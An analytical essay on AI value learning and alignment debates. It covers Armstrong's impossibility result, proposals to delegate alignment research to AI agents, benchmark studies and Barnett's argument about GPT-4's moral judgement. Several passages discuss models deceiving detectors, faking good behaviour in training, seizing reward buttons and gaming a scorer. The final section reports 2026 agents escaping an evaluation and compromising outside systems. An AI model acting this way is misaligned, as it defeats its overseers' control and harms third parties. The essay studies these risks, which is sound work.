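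Questions about values have the same problem. A debate about the smoker might narrow down to whether her liking for tonight's cigarette reflects what she wants or is a mistake. That question is as short as whether a receipt is for £12 or £21, but the judge can't settle it by looking at the evidence, because the smoker's behaviour fits both answers.

### Delegating alignment research

If people cannot judge alignment research well enough, they might have AI systems do it for them. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a plan in 2025. Developers would build agents about as skilled as the best human experts, establish that the agents behaved safely and were not pretending to, and hand the research over to them. The agents would then do the same for more capable successors, so the developers would not have to work out how to align machines far more capable than themselves.

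Yudkowsky objected in a comment under the proposal, asking how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could ever have grounds to trust an AI's. He accepted that developers can train an AI to produce solutions they can check, but said the AI will learn to exploit any "flaws in our own verifier". He imagined a foundation that runs an essay contest about its own mistakes and always gives the prize to someone who says that AI is even less dangerous than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on the judges' verdicts would learn to reassure them. He compared long and complicated plans for avoiding this problem to a perpetual motion machine so elaborate that its inventor has lost track of how the conservation laws apply to it.

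Even a fairly accurate checker can fail in this way. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 arguments, ten of which are sound, and reviewers approve all ten, along with 5 per cent of the rest. They will approve about 60 arguments, about 50 of them unsound. If the AI then learns from their approval, it will write more unsound arguments like those 50. By contrast, multiplying the factors exposes every wrong factorisation, so it doesn't matter how many wrong ones people submit.

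The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker in one respect. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part because so much evidence supports the conservation of energy. As another commenter pointed out, no law with comparable support rules out trustworthy work from an AI that people cannot fully check. Yudkowsky replied that he was not claiming such work was impossible, but asking what the plan was. His comparison is still a good reason to ask where reliable judgement enters any chain of delegation.

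Clymer illustrated his answer with simulated copies of Yudkowsky. A copy that can do three months of work would help to create one that can do six months of work, and so on until the copies could do decades of it. Because each step is small, a copy would mainly have to check that its successor was not faking. For the judgement at the start of the chain, Clymer suggested that developers look at how an agent changes its mind. If it responds to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable humans do, they could trust it to reach conclusions they had not reached. This is easier to check than the conclusions, but people who misjudge arguments may also misjudge what counts as a sensible response to them.

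Clymer thought the main job left to humans was to make sure the first agents were not faking, and thought researchers could learn how by experiment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were writing, doubted that experiments could teach them this. He argued that when researchers detect signs of deception and train against them, they mostly cannot tell whether they have removed the deception or only the signs. Someone else suggested discarding any model that shows the signs and trying another training method, so that no model is trained to hide them. This puts less pressure on the detector. But if nearly every method produces deceptive models, most models that pass will be deceptive ones the detector missed, just as most of the approved arguments were unsound.

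An agent could also fail without deceiving anyone. A commenter imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. She might do great damage even though her kindness was genuine. An AI could likewise behave well in every test and then reason about new moral problems in ways that people would reject. Clymer replied that the agents would follow instructions and would not need to solve new moral problems, at least when the stakes were high. The commenter pointed out that they would be making almost all the decisions about how to build their successors.

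Bowkis and colleagues also argue that delegation could go badly wrong even if the agents are entirely honest. Like Yudkowsky, they expect training on human approval to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the filename could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

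Errors are also more dangerous when they are related. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers all rest on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, that chance is one in five. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions too.

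Human scientists also share assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. That delay did little harm, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may deploy it before anything exposes the mistake.

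### Failures that a benchmark can score

Delegation has worked much better on problems where a score can do part of the checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour, and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero.

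For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

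The agents' success depended on failures that someone could score. Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because they already had public benchmarks, and contrast them with harder tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge. They warn that the results may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge. Even for failures that could be scored, the agents needed more than one benchmark, because methods they developed against only one did not generalise.

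People had also settled the value questions before the agents started. The benchmarks already counted giving in to a user's false belief as a failure, so the agents did not have to work out that a model should resist it. The power-seeking benchmarks penalise harmful or covert actions taken for a "gratuitous advantage", and someone had to decide which advantages are gratuitous. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that, in future, people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. Defenders of value learning can count this as progress, since people can read a benchmark's examples one at a time and dispute them.

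But agents cannot work on failures that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures in new systems from the failures of earlier ones. The model would have to learn from failures that people eventually recognised, so it might do little to reveal the kind they consistently miss.

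## Whether the moved part is more widely shared

Even if nobody can prove that an error model is right, people might agree on one. Armstrong defends value learning on these grounds, although he and Mindermann proved that nobody can infer a person's values from behaviour without making a normative assumption. He reasons that people must already share the assumptions they need, because they work out what others want all the time and mostly reach similar conclusions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants* he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Designers could extract the assumptions people already use, rather than derive the right ones from first principles, and a machine given those assumptions could learn anyone's values from their behaviour.

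### What people assume about Alice

A single call in poker does not show whether Alice wants Bob's money or wants to please him by losing. To find out, most people would look at how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she sees his cards. If she sees that he has the better hand and calls anyway, she is surely more interested in Bob than in the money.

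Armstrong agrees that people could soon tell which Alice they were dealing with, but only because they already assume a great deal about her. Her confession is evidence of love if people tend to be honest with close friends, and her call is evidence if she knows which hand wins and acts on that knowledge. Without such assumptions, Alice could want only money and still do everything a woman in love with Bob would do, at the table and away from it. Armstrong considers this Alice a possible agent, though one who doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

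In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong explains the agreement by supposing that everyone has an empathy module, E, which takes a history of someone's behaviour and returns an estimate of what that person wants. If h is a record of Alice's behaviour in ordinary circumstances, two onlookers, H and J, will make similar estimates of what she wants (E<sub>H</sub>(h) ≈ E<sub>J</sub>(h)). Alice gets a similar result when she applies her own module to her private deliberations, so she will often confirm that they have read her correctly. Armstrong thinks the modules are alike because evolution varies them little. People also have a prediction module, which uses the estimate to forecast what Alice will do next. Since the two modules evolved together, the forecasts are usually good, and people feel that they have read her wants directly from the facts.

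An observer without the module could badly misjudge what people want. An exchange under *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* considers an alien that notices opportunities for easy profit all around us. Since we don't take them, it might conclude that we don't want to be rich. A human would guess that we hadn't noticed them. The alien could test this by pointing one out and seeing whether we took it, but in general it would have to work out what each person had noticed, forgotten or passed over for something better.

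In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation of her rather than a fact about the world. On his view, an AI could predict people perfectly, decide that they are fully rational, and not be mistaken. It would reach our interpretation only if designers gave it the human empathy module, and he accepts that doing this is part of the challenge.

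Veedrac, the forum user whose comment prompted that post, thinks this goes too far. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and neither version is much simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac argues that it is likewise a fact that people prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, whichever sign a modeller gives to happiness, and that an observer who understood consciousness could discover this. If so, designers would not need a shared assumption to rule out the theory that the smoker wants to be ill. They would still have to weigh tonight's pleasure against the later harm, since she really experiences both.

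### Labels for a clickbait detector

Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives an example of how designers already use shared assumptions. Programmers at a social network want to reduce clickbait. They collect some examples, look at how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find posts that attract similar engagement. They then label the clear cases among those posts, retrain the network, and repeat until the results look right.

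If the programmers were training a network to find photographs of dogs, they could check their labels against a fairly objective definition. But clickbait is roughly whatever people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The programmers can measure what people click on, but they have to use their own judgement about what people want to see when they choose the examples, label the posts and decide that the network has finished learning. Even a correction that feels like fixing a bug may add one of their assumptions about what users want.

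Armstrong thinks the programmers are entitled to do this, because most users would make similar judgements. Moving the problem seems to help here. Nobody has to write a theory of what people want to read, and a user who disagrees with a label can say so. But he warns that programmers and users will sometimes disagree. He also expects the detector to do badly on new kinds of post, because human assumptions about preferences evolved piecemeal and follow no single principle that a machine could extend. The programmers would then have to add more assumptions.

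Even on ordinary posts, people have limited agreement about what counts as clickbait. When three people labelled about 3,000 tweets for a 2016 study by Martin Potthast and colleagues, their agreement beyond chance was about 0.35 out of 1. If a quarter of the tweets are clickbait, any two labellers disagree about roughly one tweet in four. This result is consistent with Armstrong's claim, which is only that people agree far more than agents with random assumptions would. But a company that followed one labeller's judgement would often contradict another's.

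### Whether the assumptions are easier to find than the values

In the comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argued that designers should find it easier to learn how people interpret each other than to learn what people value, because they would need to do it only once. Designers who learned Alice's values would still know nothing about Bob's, but if they learned how people interpret each other, they could work out both. A critic replied that this might save computation but made the problem no easier conceptually, since designers would still have to solve it the first time.

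The critic also doubted that designers should want a copy of people's current judgements. Suppose Bob thinks Alice wants his money, but would realise after long reflection that she wants his company. A machine that copies Bob's current judgement will make the same mistake. To correct it, the machine needs an error model for Bob as well as for Alice.

Armstrong replied that he wanted to find what he calls proto-preferences in the brain and combine them, not take anyone's current verdict as final. A proto-preference is a partial model that a person forms of a real or imagined situation, with some of the outcomes labeled as better or worse. The smoker might imagine her next cigarette and label it good, then imagine herself coughing at sixty and label that bad. Her wish not to crave cigarettes is also a proto-preference, one about her own preferences, and it would help decide how much weight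 the others get. Armstrong would give some proto-preferences very little weight but was reluctant to discard any, because he could not tell where discarding them would end.

The critic objected that Armstrong's own theorem applies unchanged to proto-preferences, and that the methods people use to detect them in each other are just as impossible to identify. Armstrong conceded much of this. He admitted that he had phrased his claim about only needing to extract people's assumptions "somewhat poorly", and agreed that extracting them is no easier than finding the proto-preferences. He denied only that finding the proto-preferences is impossible.

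Armstrong's reason is that the theorem concerns behaviour, and a brain contains more information than behaviour reveals. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* builds on the point that the two versions of Alice make the same call by different calculations. He acknowledges that he is still making a normative assumption, namely that the labels in a person's mental models, once combined, correspond to what she really wants.

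The theorem therefore does not establish the critic's claim that looking inside leaves designers no better off. That claim also requires the workings of a brain to allow as many incompatible interpretations as behaviour does. A chess computer gives this premise some support. An engineer can describe the computer as maximising its score or as minimising the negative of its score, and the wires carry the same voltages either way. But the engineer can often decide between the descriptions by looking at what the signals are connected to, such as the part that detects checkmate. A commenter under *Is my result wrong?* argued that Armstrong's reasoning would also prove that computers have no files, because files too are only a useful way of describing what a machine does. That is a fair warning against concluding that people have no values, but the comparison helps designers less, because people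 wrote the conventions that determine what counts as a file, and nobody has written any for the brain.

Armstrong needs a way to tell which labels in Alice's head reflect her own preferences. If she imagines what Bob would enjoy, her brain may mark an outcome as good because it is good for him. The critic raised this problem and predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not identify people's models well enough now or within ten years. Armstrong accepted that reading these models from the brain was mainly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum, but he hoped that knowing what to look for would help designers judge when simpler methods fail, for instance when people are likely to lie about what they want.

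The critic also worried that a machine that copied a person's models would copy her mistakes about how the world works and apply the models to strange cases she never considered. Armstrong answered with the example of the belief that one should help a drowning person when it is easy to do so. Its terms are clear in typical cases and vaguer in unusual ones, so the machine could treat the preference as strong in the former and weak in the latter. He suspected that the belief combines a wish for the person to be safe with a wish to take the credit. The machine should therefore try to help its user rescue the person, and do so itself only if she can't. This handles a typical drowning well, but the unusual cases then depend on people's preferences about their own preferences, which the machine also has to interpret. Even so, the critic said this seemed the most promising approach to value learning.

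Armstrong argues in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* that a machine cannot learn the shared assumptions just by observing people either. People produce a lot of data, but mostly for other people, who fill in whatever it leaves implicit. Friends who agree that drunkenness impairs judgement seldom need to say so. The most widely shared assumptions may therefore be the ones people state least often, although language models have learned a great deal about human judgement from text.

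### Where people stop agreeing

Armstrong cites a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller as evidence that empathy modules differ between cultures. Miller asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, India, to explain other people's behaviour. In one case, a lawyer was riding a motorcycle to court when a tyre burst and his passenger fell and hit his head. The lawyer left him at a hospital and went on to court, and the passenger later died. American adults tended to refer to the lawyer's character, such as his irresponsibility, while Hindu adults more often mentioned his circumstances, such as his duty to his client or the possibility that the injury had not looked serious.

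A value learner with the American assumptions might infer that the lawyer cares more about his career than about his passenger, and help him get to court faster next time. One with the Hindu assumptions might infer that he cares about both but misjudged the injury, and tell him how badly hurt the passenger was. Miller also found that young children in the two countries gave similar explanations and that the difference grew with age. This suggests that people learn part of how they interpret each other from their culture, so evolution alone cannot guarantee that everyone will interpret others the same way.

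More recently, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked people in ten societies to judge wrongs such as theft, committed either deliberately or by accident. The societies differed widely in how much intent mattered, and it mattered far more to people in Los Angeles than to people on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. A machine that combined their judgements would need a rule for how far a mistake excuses someone, and they would not all accept the same rule.

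People can also misjudge someone they know well when the situation is unfamiliar. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in a hypothetical illness, and the people who would have to decide for them, often relatives, tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. Trying harder to empathise may not help much. In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley found that imagining another person's perspective did not make people better at judging that person's thoughts, feelings or preferences, but talking to the person did.

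A powerful AI could create situations much stranger than a hypothetical illness. Armstrong expects people's empathy modules to fail if humans can modify themselves freely or merge with AIs. He considers the universe of *Star Trek* more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are mostly exaggerated modern humans, while people in that period had very different ideas about society and good behaviour. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering". When physicists gave up the ether, some of their earlier results still held, but they had to find a new framework and extend those results to it.

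People could come to disagree in this way about the smoker's goal of doing what she really wants. If she could edit her own mind, she could end the conflict by removing either her craving for cigarettes or her wish to quit. Most people today would probably choose to remove the craving, because they regard it as the mistake. If she could also edit how much she cares about her future, or replace her whole personality, they might no longer agree on which changes served her. A machine that had learned everything they agree on in ordinary cases could still have no basis for choosing among these changes.

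People can also agree and be wrong. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine how alignment is affected by arguments that evolution undermines our moral beliefs. One might argue, for example, that if our ancestors came to favour their own group because this helped them leave descendants, we would find it natural to do so whether or not it was right. Our agreement about it would then be poor evidence that it is right. This worry is serious for anyone who thinks that some values are correct whatever people believe, but less so for Armstrong, who says that we choose the assumptions because they fit our intuitions. Even he wants to leave room for moral improvement, though, and a machine that enforced every assumption people share today could prevent it.

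### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, without requiring designers to identify the true moral theory first. This could make the moved part much easier to agree on. A Catholic, a Buddhist and an atheist may all want an AI never to assist torture, and they can adopt that rule without settling whether God exists.

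One option he considers is an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that experts who had helped draw up a list of rights said they agreed on it provided nobody asked them why. But people who agree on the wording of a right can disagree about what it requires. For instance, the Declaration protects both free expression and a person's reputation, and an AI that edits newspaper articles would often have to choose between them.

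Another route is to ask what principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. This stops them from choosing rules that favour themselves, but they can still disagree about which rules to choose. John Rawls argued that people behind the veil would protect whoever ends up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi, who used a similar device, argued that they would maximise average welfare. Suppose an AI can give half the population 10 units of welfare and the other half 4, or give everyone 5. Under Harsanyi's rule it should choose the first option, which has an average of 7. Under Rawls's it should choose the second, because nobody gets less than 5. People who accept the veil as a fair procedure still have to decide how much risk someone behind it should take.

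Gabriel's remaining approach is social choice, which combines people's views by a method such as voting. Different methods can produce different results from the same views. Suppose 100 people vote on whether an AI should leave smokers alone, warn them, or refuse to help them buy cigarettes.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Leave alone | Warn | Refuse |
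| 35 | Refuse | Warn | Leave alone |
| 25 | Warn | Refuse | Leave alone |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the AI leaves smokers alone. If the voters eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and hold a run-off, warning drops out and refusal wins by 60 votes to 40. But if they compare the options in pairs, warning wins, because it beats leaving smokers alone by 60 to 40 and refusal by 65 to 35. Anyone who can foresee these results can argue for the method that produces the result she wants, so people who disagree about smokers will then disagree about which voting method to use.

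The parliamentary approach to alignment that Dale and Saad favour raises a similar question. In the usual moral parliament, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain over what to do. This lets a minority view win on the issues its supporters care about most. But people who disagree about morality will also disagree about how plausible each theory is, and so about how many delegates it should get.

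*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to using preferences as the target. It proposes that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. An AI tutor following such standards would help a pupil learn to do his homework, even if he wanted it done for him. Parents who disagree about religion and politics can often agree on what a tutor is for. Such standards can also remove the need to find out what someone really wants. An AI pharmacist could tell the smoker about the risks and offer her nicotine patches without deciding whether tonight's cigarette is a mistake.

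This seems to increase agreement about roles that people already understand. People have long experience of teachers and pharmacists, including bad ones, and can use it to say what the standards should forbid. But they have no such experience of an AI that runs much of an economy. They would disagree about what it should aim for and who is entitled to take part in the negotiation. Future generations, whom it would also affect, cannot take part.

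People who disagree about values can still agree on a procedure, as when the losers of an election accept the result. They still need to share some values, such as the belief that everyone's vote should count, and they usually expect the winners to respect certain limits. If the result were irreversible, the losers would have less reason to accept it, since they could not hope to win next time. Agreement on a procedure may therefore be weakest for the most important decisions about powerful AI, which could be irreversible.

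A voting procedure also needs votes that express what people want, so it still needs an error model. In a vote on banning smoking for one evening, the smoker described earlier, who discounts hyperbolically, would oppose a ban tonight but support one tomorrow. Even if everyone agreed that her vote should count as much as anyone else's, they would still have to decide whether to ask her on the evening of the ban or the day before.

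## Language models as a test case: was the problem shrunk or moved again?

Armstrong hoped that designers could extract the assumptions people use when they interpret each other. Language models may have picked up many of these assumptions from text, although nobody wrote an error model for them. If someone describes the smoker to a model and asks what she wants, it will probably answer that she wants to quit and finds it hard. If models can judge such cases about as well as people do, designers may no longer have to write the judgements down.

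### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, used this point against MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger used to treat two tasks as hard: specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. He thinks GPT-4 showed that the first task was easier than MIRI had suggested, and concludes that MIRI should probably think alignment somewhat easier than it did before.

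Barnett's argument depends on the difference between an AI that understands human values and a function that people can use. An AI might understand values perfectly and then lie or stay silent, which would leave designers no better off. GPT-4 answers moral questions when asked, and its answers are generally reasonable. Barnett expected that designers would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and treat the replies as an adequate "human value function". By "adequate" he meant about as good as humans, and he thought GPT-4 was probably approaching that level but not yet there. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected a very capable AI to misunderstand them.

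Barnett bases the standard of human-level judgement on his reading of Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user describes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out of it. He could add that she must be alive, and then not badly burned, but he would keep finding conditions he had left out. Yudkowsky wrote that a complete wish would have to contain all the judgements "you would make". Barnett points out that an ordinary person's brain already contains those, so a model that matched ordinary people's judgement would have most of what the wish lacked.

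In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, in 2024, Barnett argued that human values are complicated, but an instruction to maximise the output of one particular program is short. Designers with a good enough program would still have to make an AI care about a target, but that target would be simple to point to.

### Predicting values and having them

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said that values are complicated, so designers have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, which are separate from its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect it to work. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

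A defender of MIRI in the same discussion explained why preferences should be harder to instil than beliefs. If an AI has false beliefs about chemistry, reality "bites back" because the AI makes bad predictions, and whatever corrects those beliefs will tend to improve its reasoning elsewhere. An AI that does not care about people can predict chemical reactions just as well as one that does, so prediction errors won't correct its indifference.

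Another commenter objected that designers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct as reliably as bad predictions. A model that learned never to lie, for instance, could learn from further examples when a lie is acceptable. The defender replied that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well during training because it expected this to help it later, and training would reward it exactly as much as an AI with the intended goal. Such an AI is possible in principle, but we can't infer from this how often training produces one.

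Turner asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Researchers call the loss in its first stage of training "predictive", but that name is not evidence about what the trained model contains. An example from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes it equally doubtful that a model contains human values just because it answers moral questions well. He imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate the physics of the universe from a vast number of starting conditions, keep the simulations that matched a given text, and use them to predict the next words. It would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4. But it would represent only physics, so designers who wanted to make human values its goal would find no part of it that represented those values.

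So good answers do not show that a model contains a concept of human values that designers could make it pursue. Real language models are nothing like this computer, and they may well use concepts similar to ours. Wentworth accepted that studying their internal workings could provide relevant evidence, but he doubted that findings about today's models would hold for much more capable ones.

Another commenter reduced Barnett's position to a short program that calls GPT and asks what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, yet nobody would think this solved any part of alignment. Several people thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, while a model built into the system could follow all of the system's reasoning.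 That is a real advantage, but it would help only if the rest of the system acted on the model's answers.

Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty in 2024. Any function that rates outcomes has to exist physically, perhaps as a person who presses a button. An AI that experimented to find out what controlled its reward might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button worked better than doing good. But Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than producing it and because tools with no goals of their own can help with the judging. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether people can detect errors in what a capable AI does.

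### Is human-level judgement enough?

Soares disputed Barnett's standard. He argued that the difficult part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that a model has not done this just because it knows to call an ambulance for a woman in labour when the car has a flat tyre. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was aware of much subtler moral points, and was nearly as good as ordinary people at whatever they could do. Soares agreed with the comparison but denied that it helped, because he did not think ordinary people could single out such concepts directly either.

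The same judge could be accurate enough for choosing among a few plans but not among millions. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but looks better to the judge than every sound plan. A person who considers 20 plans and picks the one the judge rates highest has about one chance in 50,000 of picking a disastrous one. A machine that searches ten million plans and uses the same judge will almost certainly pick a disastrous one.

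Barnett did not think MIRI could fairly demand a higher standard, because Yudkowsky had written that by alignment he meant only an AI that was not almost certain to kill everyone, rather than anything "ideal or perfect". But even a modest goal may need a judge that makes very few serious errors if a powerful search can find them, so Soares can reject human-level judgement without asking for perfection. His objection is much weaker against a system that considers a handful of plans and then asks a person.

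Soares also thought that careful people could identify what is worth optimising indirectly, by pointing an AI at a process of human reflection. He doubted that a language model's imitation of that process could be used instead, because small flaws in how the model represents people's reasoning about values might compound until it reached very different conclusions. He guessed that getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, was at least 80 per cent of the alignment problem. If he is right, a perfect answer to what the goal should be would remove at most a fifth of the difficulty.

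### What MIRI had said before

Barnett's historical claim depends on how MIRI divided the difficulty before language models were good. His best evidence is a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and explained first that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. He also said that "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process", but in the same sentence he added the need to ensure that the system's search for good actions is correctly connected to the objective it has learned.

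Barnett also quotes a page he believes Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital, an alignment wiki. It describes an ideal function from a physical description of the universe to its true value. It adds that a rule for learning this function from evidence could plausibly be much shorter than the function itself, but that as of 2017 "nobody has yet floated any formal proposal" that survived criticism. So MIRI had already considered moving the value specification problem into something smaller. Barnett reads the passage as an admission that the smaller problem was also unsolved.

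The best quotation for the other side comes from Soares, who wrote in the abstract of his paper on value learning, several years before GPT-4, that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes denying that it was about what an AI could understand. A defender of MIRI likewise explained that the broom has the wrong objective but no false beliefs. In this account, the story illustrates how hard it is to define even a small task so that a system pursuing it to the limit does no damage.

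Both sides can be right about these quotations, since an objective that leaves things out is what Barnett means by a failure of specification. He has good evidence that MIRI presented specification as a serious difficulty in its own right, and Yudkowsky and Soares have good evidence that they always listed a second difficulty, making a system care. The quotations do not show how much of the problem each difficulty was supposed to account for. Soares wrote that he had "long said" the larger share lay in aiming a system at anything at all, but his remark in the 2017 talk gives no proportions. The critics therefore did not invent a new difficulty after GPT-4 appeared, though they may have given an old one more weight.

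Bensinger and Yudkowsky did get one forecast wrong. Bensinger acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the fate of the Earth was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If AI had learned language that late, designers would have had little time to use it for alignment. Instead, they have had several years with models that can discuss human values but are not superintelligent. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Yudkowsky granted that language models were a small reason for hope, because designers might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of an AI's thinking. He thought this mattered less than the bad news that deep learning produces systems nobody can read.

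Barnett thought MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than its old ones. A year later, he called his wording careless and restated the main point without the history. Around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected a system to pursue a subtly wrong goal to its logical extreme, as the broom did. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean.

### How well models predict moral judgement

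Experiments support Barnett on ordinary cases. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios with the average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. In a 2025 study by Dillion and others, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

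If the scenarios range from great kindness to murder, a judge can reach a correlation of 0.95 and still misjudge the close cases. In 2025, Sarah Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in some of the scenarios so that their meaning changed a great deal. People's ratings changed much more than GPT-4's, which suggests that the model was responding partly to familiar wording. The same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that language models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in moral dilemmas, and also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to tell a friend the truth and when she asks whether to keep it from him.

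These studies tested models that are now old. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than GPT-4o on compliance with the company's specification, which suggests that later models are better at applying written standards to everyday requests. These scores do not measure agreement with people's moral judgements in general.

### What became smaller

Designers have gained a lot on the size test. Nobody had to write out the judgements GPT-4 makes about burning buildings, because training extracted them from text people had written for other reasons. The model is enormous, but designers can refer to its judgements with a short instruction.

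But a shorter description of the right goal helps less if the description of every wrong goal gets shorter too, as one commenter argued about how training selects goals. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chance of being the one the AI acquires. In an early model, human values might take 60 bits to specify, and some harmful goal that earns equally good scores might take 50. In a better model, which represents the whole world more conveniently, they might take 30 and 20. Human values are now much easier to specify, but the harmful goal is still 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, times as likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, and training does not follow such a simple rule. The example shows only that a shorter description does not by itself make the right goal more likely.

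The detection test also gives a mixed result. Anyone can ask a language model about a case and dispute its answer, which was not possible with an error model that was only a set of parameters. This is a large improvement for ordinary cases. But a language model that has learned what people say will tend to repeat their mistakes, and its answers are weak evidence of how it will behave when it has a task to complete.

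Agreement improved less. A model trained on the writing of millions of people avoids some of a single labeller's quirks, but that writing does not represent everyone equally. Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT's answers to values surveys resembled those of people in the United States and culturally similar countries, and that the resemblance fell with cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of −0.70). People who would object to American judges may object to using GPT as a judge for the same reason.

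How much error is tolerable depends on what the judgements are for. A wrong answer about a lie to a friend usually does limited harm, and the person who asked can ignore it. As the calculation about ten million plans showed, the same error rate could be disastrous if a powerful system searched for whatever the model rated highest. Meeting the stricter standard needed for such a search has not become any easier since Yudkowsky wrote about wishes.

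The chain of delegation ends if designers use the model's present judgements, because the model already exists and they can query it. But it may not end if they want the judgements people would reach after long reflection, because they would then have to define good reflection, as they would with coherent extrapolated volition. They cannot get that definition from a model that imitates current human writing.

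### Models that exceeded their authority

Barnett wrote in 2023 that he did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or any similar task. By 2026, companies were giving language models long tasks with little supervision, so events that year bear on his prediction.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026), they did this while trying to complete their assignment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

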